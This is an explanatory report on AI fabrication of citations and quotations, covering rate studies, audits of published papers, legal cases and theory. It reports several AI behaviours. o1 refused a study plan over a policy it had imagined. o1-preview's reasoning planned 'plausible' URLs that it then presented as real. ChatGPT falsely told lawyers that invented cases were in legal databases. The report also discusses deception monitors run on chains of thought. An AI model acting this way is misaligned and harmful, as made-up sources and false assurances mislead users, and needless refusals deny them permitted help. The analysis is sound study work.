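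MASK also doesn't measure intent directly. It uses prompts in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and treats that as sufficient evidence of intent. A request for more references contains no similar incentive to mislead, so deciding whether the model meant to mislead requires other evidence.

### What OpenAI found in o1's reasoning

OpenAI's o1 models, from late 2024, were early reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. These chains of thought gave OpenAI another kind of evidence. In the December 2024 edition of the o1 system card, a safety document, OpenAI (2024) described using GPT-4o to look for deception in the chains of thought and final answers from 102,443 synthetic conversations.

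The monitor flagged 180 answers as deceptive, or 0.17%. In 91 of these, o1 imagined a policy and withheld information because of it. In one, it refused to write a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be academic cheating. OpenAI did not consider that example deception as such. Another 46 were flagged for relatively harmless reasons. The remaining 43, or 0.04%, were "intentional hallucinations", in which the model made something up and its chain of thought contained evidence that it was aware of this. These happened mainly when a user asked for references to articles, websites or books that the model couldn't look up.

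#### How far to trust the 0.04%

OpenAI reported that the monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of examples, but that is weak evidence of how well it detects such a rare event. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8% of honest answers, it would have raised about 8,200 false alarms. It raised only 180 flags in total, so its false-alarm rate on these conversations was at most 0.18%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, about 100 of those flags would be false alarms. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 honest test examples without a false alarm, which is more than a small set would contain.

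The monitor may also have missed cases, and we can't work out how many from its accuracy alone. Suppose the test set had 100 examples and all eight errors were missed deceptions. If 50 of the examples were deceptive, the monitor misses 16% of deceptions. If only 10 were, it misses 80%, and the true total could be several times higher than the one reported.

The denominator is also too broad for studying references, because most users in a varied set of conversations don't ask for sources. OpenAI did not report how many conversations included such a request. If 1,000 did, and all 43 cases came from them, the rate among them would be 4.3%.

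The first edition of the card, from September 2024, gave much higher figures: 811 flagged answers and 389 intentional hallucinations, about nine times as many as in December. Both editions covered the same number of conversations and used a monitor with the same stated accuracy. The December edition doesn't explain the drop. It refers to "o1's responses" but also describes the answers as coming from o1-preview, the earlier model, so it isn't clear whether the model improved or OpenAI changed how it sorted the results.

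#### The brownie links

An example in the September card started an argument among AI safety researchers online. A user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. o1-preview's chain of thought included the line "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The model then listed links and summaries, starting with a recipe for fudgy brownies on the website Sally's Baking Addiction. OpenAI described the references as nonexistent.

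OpenAI was somewhat reassured to find no case in which the model tried to deceive users for any reason other than satisfying their request. One critic was unconvinced and asked o1-preview whether people who request references want working links or merely plausible ones. It answered that they generally expect valid links, so by its own account fake links did not satisfy the request. The critic thought the model was more likely to have deliberately deceived the user than to have skipped an obvious check.

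Others replied that being unable to retrieve a link is different from not knowing it. Language models memorise many web addresses, and Sally's Baking Addiction is a real site with plenty of brownie recipes. When asked about the link, GPT-4o treated it as real. On this reading, "plausible" may have meant something like "reasonable", and the model was recalling links as well as it could. One person objected that the chain of thought contrasts "plausible" links with "actual" ones immediately after a statement that the model can't retrieve any, but conceded that this wasn't conclusive.

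I think the charge of deception is stronger than the recall reading allows, but it is unproven. The recall reading doesn't easily explain the contrast with "actual" links. GPT-4o's opinion is weak evidence about o1-preview, which is a different model. It would help to ask o1-preview several times, in new conversations, whether each link existed. Consistent denials would support the charge of deception, and consistent confirmations would support the recall reading.

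The failure of behaviour doesn't depend on who is right. Even if every link was an honest attempt at recall, the model presented them as sources it had found and didn't mention that it couldn't check them.

The December card replaced the brownie example with a request for papers about X-ray detectors. OpenAI wrote that a quick search for the first paper found nothing, and that the chain of thought suggests o1 knew it couldn't make up or find references. But the published excerpt contains no statement of this. It shows the model deciding which topics to cover and then listing papers, which is just as consistent with ordinary guessing.

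Research on later models hasn't settled whether fabrication is a failure of correctness or of behaviour. Researchers tested several Claude models against Anthropic's written principles for them and, with one of their methods, found that the most common violation was inventing data, citations and mathematical reasoning. The system cards had not treated fabrication as a primary concern, and the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported progress in reducing hallucination. Both findings could be true, because a model can fabricate less often while fabrication remains its most common violation. Neither shows whether the model was aware of fabricating.

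### Tests that a checker can run

A checker who has no log of what the system fetched can still question the model, preferably with web search off, because otherwise the answers show what the search engine can find.

#### Ask for the authors again

Agrawal and colleagues borrowed this test from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. They had each of six models suggest 1,000 titles on computer science topics and used exact-match web searches to decide which were real. They then asked the same model in three separate sessions who wrote each title, and had it score how much the author lists overlapped.

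When asked repeatedly who wrote a paper, a model that has learned it should name the same people each time, while one that is guessing should vary. In one example, GPT models confirmed that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but attributed it to Ran Gelles and two others in one session and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

For GPT-4, the test ranked a randomly chosen real title above a randomly chosen invented one about 88% of the time. This counts against the simplest form of the knowledge-gap explanation, because the model's answers contained information that distinguished real references from invented ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that in this sense a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating references, and that changing how it generates text might help even without retraining.

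It is a stretch to say that the model knew a fabricated title from a real one. The difference appeared only after the researchers asked the same question three times and compared the answers, and the model made no such comparison when it first wrote the title. Similarly, a person whose story changes between interviews may be lying or may just have a poor memory.

The test can also be wrong in both directions. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers agreed because the title suggests those authors. A model may also recognise a real paper without having learned who wrote it, and then its answers vary even though the paper exists.

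A library catalogue is more accurate and much cheaper for checking whether a paper exists than repeatedly asking the model who wrote it, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. Repeated questioning is useful after the catalogue check. If the paper doesn't exist and the model's answers vary, the model was probably guessing. If the paper exists but the answers vary, the reference may have been a lucky guess, and the checker should look harder at the model's other references.

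#### Ask whether the work exists

Agrawal and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a title was real, ten times, and counted the share of "yes" answers. For GPT-4, this worked about as well as asking who wrote the paper, and combining the two methods worked best. For the ChatGPT model of the time and the largest Llama 2 model, asking who wrote the paper worked better. Direct questions did worst on made-up titles that sounded likely, such as "A survey on X" when nobody had surveyed X.

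The question should go into a new conversation. In the old one, the model continues from text that includes its earlier answer, so a "yes" may reflect only consistency with that answer. The wording should also be neutral, since a question that implies doubt may lead a model to withdraw a real reference.

A "no" in a new conversation is informative but doesn't prove that the model lied earlier. After GPT-4o had answered a pressure prompt, Ren and colleagues took it out of its assigned role to try to remove the pressure, and asked whether its statement was true. Its answers agreed with their labels of honest or lying in 83.6% of cases, but these were all cases in which the model had already shown a consistent belief. With an obscure reference, the "no" may be as much a guess as the reference was.

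#### Read the reasoning, where there is any

A chain of thought comes before the final answer, so it can contain evidence about that answer that later questions can't provide. The checker should look for a statement saying that the system can't search, or that a detail is an example or a placeholder, and then check whether the answer includes this information. If it doesn't, this is a documented behaviour failure, regardless of intent.

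The absence of such a statement from the reasoning shows very little. OpenAI warns that chains of thought may not be fully legible or faithful to how the model reaches its answer, and ChatGPT shows users only a summary, which may omit the statement. Researchers have also tried to detect fabrication from a model's internal activity, but a checker who uses a commercial chatbot can't do that.

### Mata v. Avianca

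Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, according to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). His lawyers' brief relied on cases that neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find. When the court ordered copies, his lawyers supplied what appeared to be all but one of the cases. By then, ChatGPT had assured them that the cases "indeed exist" and were available in the legal databases LexisNexis and Westlaw, according to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

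The court's order, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), lists six fake opinions under names such as "Varghese", "Shaboon" and "Petersen". They are correctness failures because the cases don't exist, and behaviour failures because ChatGPT presented them as real law. "Varghese" also cited other cases that don't exist, along with real ones that don't support the points in question, as the ABA Journal reports in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

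The assurance was a separate and arguably more serious failure. ChatGPT told the lawyers that the cases were in both databases, though nothing suggests it had searched either one. It would have had no basis for the claim even if the cases had been real.

Asking whether the cases existed therefore produced the wrong answer, which fits the finding that direct questions were the weaker test for the ChatGPT model of that period. Asking for each opinion's judge, court and date in separate conversations might have exposed the fabrications. But this test might also have failed, as it did with the operations research book, because the fabricated decisions included the names of real judges, and the model could have named the same likely judge each time. ChatGPT did not produce a chain of thought in early 2023, so there was none to read.

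The evidence isn't enough to show that ChatGPT lied. MASK's definition of a lie requires a consistent belief that the cases were invented, and in its only recorded answers, ChatGPT confirmed that they were real. Those answers could reflect a false belief, no belief, or a tendency to stand by whatever the conversation already contains. Distinguishing these explanations would have required questioning the same version of the model repeatedly in new conversations.

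The lawyer didn't need to settle that question, because his own failed searches were better evidence than any assurance from the program that had produced the citations. The law firm Proskauer recounts that he had searched for some of the cases and couldn't find them, but assumed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

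## Measuring how often it happens

Published figures for how often language models invent references run from about 10% to 98%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but researchers also ask for different things and count the answers differently.

### How researchers arrive at a rate

The measured rate of fabrication depends first on the prompt. A model asked for any papers in a broad field can name famous ones, but this is harder when it has to supply a missing citation in a particular paragraph. If the prompt demands exactly 30 references, a model that can produce only eight real ones has little room to stop there. Example papers in a prompt can also cause errors. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) included them in its prompts, and in one subject, artificial intelligence, Grok 4 Fast got every reference wrong, mostly by combining the examples into new titles.

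Somebody then has to look up the references, and any that the search doesn't find count as fabricated, so a poor search produces more apparent fabrications. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in papers and preprints, and their first search left 4.9% without a match. Removing non-academic sources and repairing badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54%, and they looked for the remaining references in Google Scholar. They would have reported more than three times as many fabrications if they had stopped after the first search.

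To count a title as a match, Xu and colleagues required a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those that models wrote, so the cutoff separates the two groups fairly well. But a rule that checks only titles accepts a reference with a real title and invented authors.

The last choice is which answers to count in the denominator. Xu and colleagues left out answers that did not follow the requested format. This removed more than half of one small ByteDance model's answers, so its rate of 78.6% applies only to the rest.

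### Twenty-six models and 69 passages

In September 2026, Topaz and colleagues reported a test of 26 models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields and removed one reference from each. They then asked the models, which had no web search, for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and PubMed number or DOI.

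Discarding 359 empty or broken responses left 24,518. A program sorted these by fixed rules, and people reviewed every close match between titles.

| Outcome | Rule | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | No indexed paper has the title | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Partial match | A real paper has the title, but no identifier in the reference leads to it | 2,948 | 12.0% |
| Verifiable | A real paper has the title, and at least one identifier leads to it | 7,581 | 30.9% |
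| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 409 | 1.7% |

The 55.4% is an average over models whose rates varied widely, so it is a poor estimate for any one of them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, fabricating in 10.2% of its responses, while Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, fabricated in 98.4%. For every developer with models of different sizes in the test, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. Whether a model was open or proprietary mattered less. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, fabricated less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

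The five models first released in 2026 did better than the group as a whole. They got every field right in 31.8% of responses, compared with 14.9% for all 26 models, and fabricated in 35.3%. Their training data also extends later, so the test can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models rather than more recent data.

Even among the verifiable references, only 48.3% had the correct journal, year and authors. Most of the errors were in the author lists, only 51.7% of which were correct.

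Checking each field of a reference can separate models that produce verifiable references at similar rates. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. Opus 4.6 named the right authors in 78.7% of its verifiable references, compared with 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of all responses, the best result in the test, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.9%. GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%, and 11 of the 26 models were below 10%.

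#### How precise the figures are

The 24,518 responses come from only 69 passages, and a model may fail every time on a passage about an obscure subject. Topaz and colleagues therefore resampled whole passages rather than single responses to estimate the uncertainty in the 55.4% figure. Their 95% interval runs from 50.2% to 60.5%, about eight times as wide as it would be if every response were independent (about 0.6 percentage points either way). The interval for Opus 4.8 alone runs from 6.3% to 14.4%, so small differences between the best models may be due to chance.

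#### What the test leaves out

The test counted any real paper as verifiable, whether or not it supported the passage. A model that answered every prompt with the same famous paper, correctly described, would have had a perfect score. The test measures whether references exist and are accurate, but not how often they fail to support the passage.

The passages were also unusual because in 50 of the 69, the reference that the researchers removed was a fabrication they had found in print, so there was no real paper for the model to recover. The other 19 passages had cited real papers and served as controls. Adjusting each model's results to this planned mix of passages did not change the conclusions. The models seldom repeated the published fabrications. The titles they generated had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published ones, so a list of known fakes would not catch many new ones.

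The results also don't carry over to systems that can search, though those systems can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Counting refusals

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it often declined to answer. At the rates Topaz and colleagues observed, it would decline 521 of 1,000 requests and answer 479. Of those answers, 102 would be fabrications, which is 10.2% of all requests and 21.3% of the answers.

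Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fabricate 130 references in 1,000 requests. It declined fewer than 3% of prompts, so its rate is between 13.0% and 13.4% whether counted per request or per answer. Opus 4.8 looks better than Sonnet 4.5 per request but worse per answer.

Both percentages are correct, but they are useful to different people. Someone deciding whether to put a model into a writing tool might want to know how many fabrications it will add per thousand requests, while a reader looking at a reference that Opus 4.8 has already supplied needs the 21.3% figure. Neither figure is enough to rank models, because a model that refused every request would fabricate nothing but would also be useless.

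The rates per answer are also hard to compare because the two models answered different sets of questions. If Opus 4.8 mostly declined the hard passages, its 21.3% comes from the easier ones, and Sonnet 4.5's lead is larger than it looks. If it declined more or less at random, the comparison is fair. The published averages don't show which of these happened.

The choice hardly matters for most of the other models, because they declined less than 3% of the time. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined 14.9% of the time. The choice will matter more if developers train more models to decline.

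### Lists of computer science papers

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, in lists of 10, 20 or 30. Of the 331,809 references they could extract from the answers, 50.3% had titles with no match. The rate of unmatched titles ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

This is similar to the range of 10.2% to 98.4% for biomedicine, but partly by coincidence. The models in GhostCite could pick any paper in a field, and many of the titles that came up repeatedly were very well known, such as "U-Net" in computer vision. The models did not have to supply an identifier, and the format had no place for a refusal. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline and do not offer them as an estimate for everyday use.

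GhostCite is more informative about how much one model's rate can vary. DeepSeek-V3.1 invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in the catch-all category for other computer science. The average rate across all 13 models was 28.8% for research on language and 80.2% for digital libraries. It also rose with the date on the reference, from 27.6% for papers supposedly from 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Some of that rise must reflect the models' training cutoffs. A user who wants recent work in a small field should therefore expect a much higher rate than the model's overall rate.

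Neither the length of the list nor turning on online search had a consistent effect. The first result counts against the idea that models invent references mainly to fill a quota. The second is weak evidence about retrieval, because Xu and colleagues turned search on through a third-party service and acknowledge that this may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

Walters and Wilder's figures from 2023 are still in circulation. They found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. GhostCite reports 50.9% for GPT-5, but the two studies used different prompts, subjects and rules, so the higher figure doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse. A trend is easier to see within one study that gives every model the same passages.

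### What reaches published papers

Fabricated citations are far rarer in published papers than in tests of the models themselves, because people have chosen and perhaps checked a paper's references, most of which probably never came from a model.

Topaz and colleagues had already reported an audit of published papers in a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*. It covered the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software compared each reference with the record behind its identifier, then searched four indexes for any reference that did not match. It classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000, as fabricated. These appeared in 2,810 papers.

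Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, which is the source of the widely reported twelvefold increase. By early 2026 the rate was 56.9, fourteen times the 2023 level. The share of papers with at least one fabrication rose about tenfold over the same period, from one in 2,828 to one in 277. This increase is smaller because one paper can contain many fabrications. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, for example, 18 of 30 references were invented.

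Zhao and colleagues studied references in three preprint repositories, arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and in PubMed Central. They measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing, treated the pre-ChatGPT share as ordinary error, and counted only the excess. They did not try to determine which individual references were fabricated.

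By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references across the four repositories. Part of that total is a projection, on the assumption that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

#### Why the two counts are so far apart

The number of repositories explains only a little of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central alone for August 2025, twice as many in one month as the Lancet audit found in more than three years. The papers in that audit had about 39 checked references each, so its rate of 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is roughly one in 7,700 references. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is one in 370, about twenty times as high.

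Most of the difference probably comes from which references each team checked. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the Lancet audit covered only references with a PubMed number, which left out 28.5 million of 125.6 million. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could include it only if somebody had attached a number to it, usually another paper's. The audit therefore counted fabricated references that also had an identifier mismatch and missed those with no number.

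The auditors also counted a reference only when they were reasonably sure about it, so the 4,046 is best read as a minimum. They estimated a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real works or other errors. They did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that they found.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem, but they assume that any rise in unmatched titles after 2022 comes from hallucination. If authors also began to cite more reports and web pages that no index covers, and the cleaning steps missed them, the estimate is too high. Two other features of the method lower the estimate. It leaves out references with a real title and false authors, and it counts a fabricated title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it.

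The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true number of fabricated references. But it can't identify which references are fabricated, so a publisher who wants to correct the record needs something like the Lancet audit.

#### How far language models are to blame

People were citing nonexistent papers before ChatGPT appeared. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. One security paper from 2022 cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference, but the full proceedings contain no such paper. From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers each year had at least one citation that was untraceable or had a seriously wrong title. In 2025 the share was 1.61%. If the earlier average of 0.89% is ordinary human error, the same error rate would leave slightly under half of the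 affected papers in 2025 unexplained.

Timing alone is weak evidence. The Lancet auditors argued that papers written with a model's help would start to appear from mid-2024, given 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But 200 days after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was only June 2023, so this delay doesn't explain why the steep rise came a year later. Zhao and colleagues noticed the same gap on preprint servers, where there is little delay. They suggest that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which produce citations as part of their output. Slower uptake would also explain the gap, since authors may have used chatbots to polish their prose for a year before using them for citations.

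The Lancet auditors also mention deliberate misconduct, changes in what the archive indexes, and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible causes. They found one pair of authors at the centre of 11 papers in a single surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills may well use language models too, so a fabricated reference in a mill's paper may still have come from a model.

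Zhao and colleagues have the better evidence of a link. Subfields of arXiv where abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same is true of individual manuscripts. The increase on arXiv came mostly from papers with a small share of fabricated references. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for papers in which at least half match nothing. This pattern fits many authors taking a few references from a model without checking them better than it fits a small number of fraudsters.

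These are still correlations, and authors who let a model write their prose may be careless about references in other ways. But it is hard to think of another cause that would appear in physics, biology, medicine and social science within the same two years, so language models are very likely the main reason for the increase. They don't account for every fabricated reference, and neither audit can show that a model wrote any particular one.

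### Quotations

There is much less evidence on quotations. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of references from models and well over 100 million from published papers. The largest test of quotations in this report covers 1,053 answers about the news, and there seems to be no audit on a similar scale of invented quotations in published books or articles. The main reason is that somebody has to open the source to check a quotation, whereas a program can look up a title.

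#### Quotations in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports a test of quotation accuracy that the EBU ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers, judging whether each direct quotation matched the cited source and was attributed to the right speaker.

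Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with a quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least. Most answers contained no quotation, so answers with a significant quotation problem made up about 5% of the total. The versions tested are now more than a year old.

The 12% combines errors that need different repairs:

- Gemini wrote that people describe Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", words that are not in the source it cited and that it seems to have invented.
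- Perplexity altered a union leader's sentence about "savage pay cuts" so that she spoke of "drastic pay reductions" instead.
- ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", though the source it cited correctly attributed the words to his economy minister.

EBU does not give separate rates for the three.

An earlier BBC test, from February 2025, had a similar result. Nieman Lab reports that 13% of the quotations taken from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. Comparing this figure with the EBU's doesn't show how much the assistants had improved by the summer, because the BBC's is a share of quotations and the EBU's is a share of answers. An answer with five quotations and one mistake counts once in the EBU's figure.

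The EBU's journalists also produced one of the few figures relevant to unsupported citations. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of all answers, and in 72% of Gemini's. These problems include claims that the cited source did not support, but also answers that gave no source at all, so the rate for unsupported citations alone must be lower.

#### Finding out who said it

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. Because the tools received the exact words, the test measures how often they name the wrong source, not how often they change or invent quotations.

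In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations, with no other information, and asked them to name each quotation's author. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were right about 25% to 27% of the time on one set of quotations and 21% to 23% on another. At least six of the 11 models were right less than 10% of the time on both sets.

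This doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 misattributes three quotations in four. An answer that names nobody also counts as a failure, even though it is the right answer for an unfamiliar quotation. The quotations were also harder than the ones people usually ask about. To compare demographic groups, Berman and colleagues matched authors for fame, measured by number of Google results, which brought in many lesser-known people. The answer key came from an existing collection of quotations, so if a wrong attribution survived their filtering, a model that named the real author would have been marked wrong.

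These problems presumably affect every group, so they matter less for comparisons between groups. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group in the first set. A second prompt asked for the context of the quotation without mentioning the author. GPT-5.1 then named nobody for 47.1% of the quotations from white men and 63.9% of those from Black women. Berman and colleagues call this omission "suppression". It leaves the reader without the right name, but it isn't a misattribution because the answer doesn't give a false one.

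#### False quotations in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors and labels false quotations separately. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* records ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. The court's order named only six fake opinions, so the ten presumably include invented cases that those opinions cited.

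Willison (2025) reported 116 cases in the database in May 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, according to the company blog Vaquill. These totals cover every kind of error, but most of the cases involve fabricated citations. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, analysed an early version with 342 cases, of which 91% involved fabricated cases or citations. Nearly 10% combined these with both false quotations and misrepresentations. False quotations therefore appeared in at least about 30 of the 342 cases, and in more if some cases had false quotations without both of the other errors.

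None of this gives a rate. Charlotin explains, in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database tracks court decisions and not the larger number of fake citations in filings. A false quotation is included only if an opponent or a judge notices it and the court mentions it in a decision. The database probably understates false quotations more than fabricated cases, because a fabricated case is easy to notice when nobody can find it, while an altered quotation from a real case looks correct until somebody reads the original.

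## Finding the cause in pretraining and decoding

Mistakes in training text explain some wrong citations and many misquotations. But Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a model trained only on true statements can still write false ones, because it predicts text well.

### Why a good predictor writes falsehoods

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from the other facts in the training data. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule.

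Any training set will lack some arbitrary facts. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates what share of future observations will contain facts missing from the set. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose that of ten posts about lunches, three describe the same lunch, two describe another, and five each describe a lunch that no other post mentions. The estimate is 5/10, so about half of future posts should describe a lunch that these ten don't. Since so many lunches appear only once, many others must have narrowly missed appearing at all. Kalai and Vempala call this estimate the monofact rate.

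The theorem also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to language models. A model is calibrated if, on average, the statements it writes with a given probability z also appear in real text with probability z.

Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. Suppose a model spreads 10% of its probability evenly over 100 lunches that aren't in its training data. Only one of them happened, but that one accounts for 10% of future posts. The model is perfectly calibrated on this group, yet 99% of the lunches it writes about from the group never happened.

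If half of future posts will describe an unseen lunch, a calibrated model therefore has to give about half its probability to unseen lunches. It can't distinguish the real ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid these falsehoods, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give no probability to half of what people go on to write.

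For n training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

> hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Suppose there are a million posts, half of them each describing a lunch that appears nowhere else. Suppose also that miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.05, and that there are a million possible false lunches for every real one. The bound is then 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 44% of the lunches the model describes are false.

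The theorem assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that the documents are independent samples, each with at most one fact and no falsehoods. It also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, though weaker versions relax this. Real text breaks most of these conditions. Kalai and Vempala chose an idealised setting to show that hallucination arises even there, but they acknowledge that some messy features of real text might reduce it.

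Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on very simple models. They used film records that list an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the share of records that appeared only once (the monofact rate). As this rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the large gap at the top end because miscalibration rose too.

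Researchers deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, but this result suggests that removing all of them may make fabrication worse.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to a model straight after pretraining. Later training can reduce hallucination, though the model loses some calibration, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable despite the paper's title.

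### The exception for references

Kalai and Vempala argue that the theorem, which explains why models invent details such as what someone ate for lunch, gives no statistical reason for them to invent references. The theorem covers facts that appear only once in the training data, and few titles should be that rare. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible instead.

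Kalai and Vempala say the exception doesn't cover papers so new that other pages haven't mentioned them yet. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models invented nearly all the references they dated to 2025.

Kalai and Vempala's argument is about titles, but a user who asks for a paper showing that nurses make more errors at night needs the link between that finding and a paper. That link may appear in only one or two places in the training data, even if the title appears in fifty. The exception is therefore more convincing when a user asks who wrote a paper than when a user asks for a source for a claim.

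### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, is more general and covers causes other than rare facts. They asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, from two other universities, in 2005 and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; he finished it in 2001.

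The paper's main idea is that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. To make this precise, it turns the language model into a judge. Half of the statements in an imaginary test are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. If there are E possible falsehoods, the model accepts a statement when it would write it with a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Then:

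> error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ falsehoods) − δ

The last term, δ, is another measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

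The inequality holds because both kinds of misclassification lead to false statements. If the model accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, it writes each of them with a probability above 1/E, so it writes falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects valid statements, it writes them too rarely. Calibration keeps the missing probability among the rejected statements, and most of it goes to falsehoods because few rejected statements are valid. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

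If a model misjudges 10% of references, there are 1,000 plausible fakes for each real one, and δ is 0.02, then at least 0.2 − 0.001 − 0.02, or about 18%, of the references it writes will be false.

The same paper also improves the 2024 bound. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so that bound subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which usually leaves no guaranteed minimum error rate. The new version subtracts only 2/364, about half a point. If a fifth of 100 million training examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

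For references, the main advantage of the inequality is that it applies whatever the cause of the misclassification. The training data may not include the paper, or the model may have seen it many times and still be unable to distinguish it from a fake. The disadvantage is that the inequality doesn't identify the cause.

### When a model has seen the paper but can't store it

Even a model with billions of weights may not have room for every paper ever published, because the same weights also have to store grammar, programming languages and everything else in the corpus.

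*The Cost of Compression* (2026) analyses what happens when a model has too little memory left for a set of facts. Suppose 1,000 papers each appeared in one of 16 journals, with no pattern to predict which. Storing the journals takes 4 bits per paper, or 4,000 bits in total. If the model has only 2,000 bits available, it will get some journals wrong however often it has seen them. The paper treats this as a separate cause of error from missing data, and doesn't offer it as a complete theory of hallucination.

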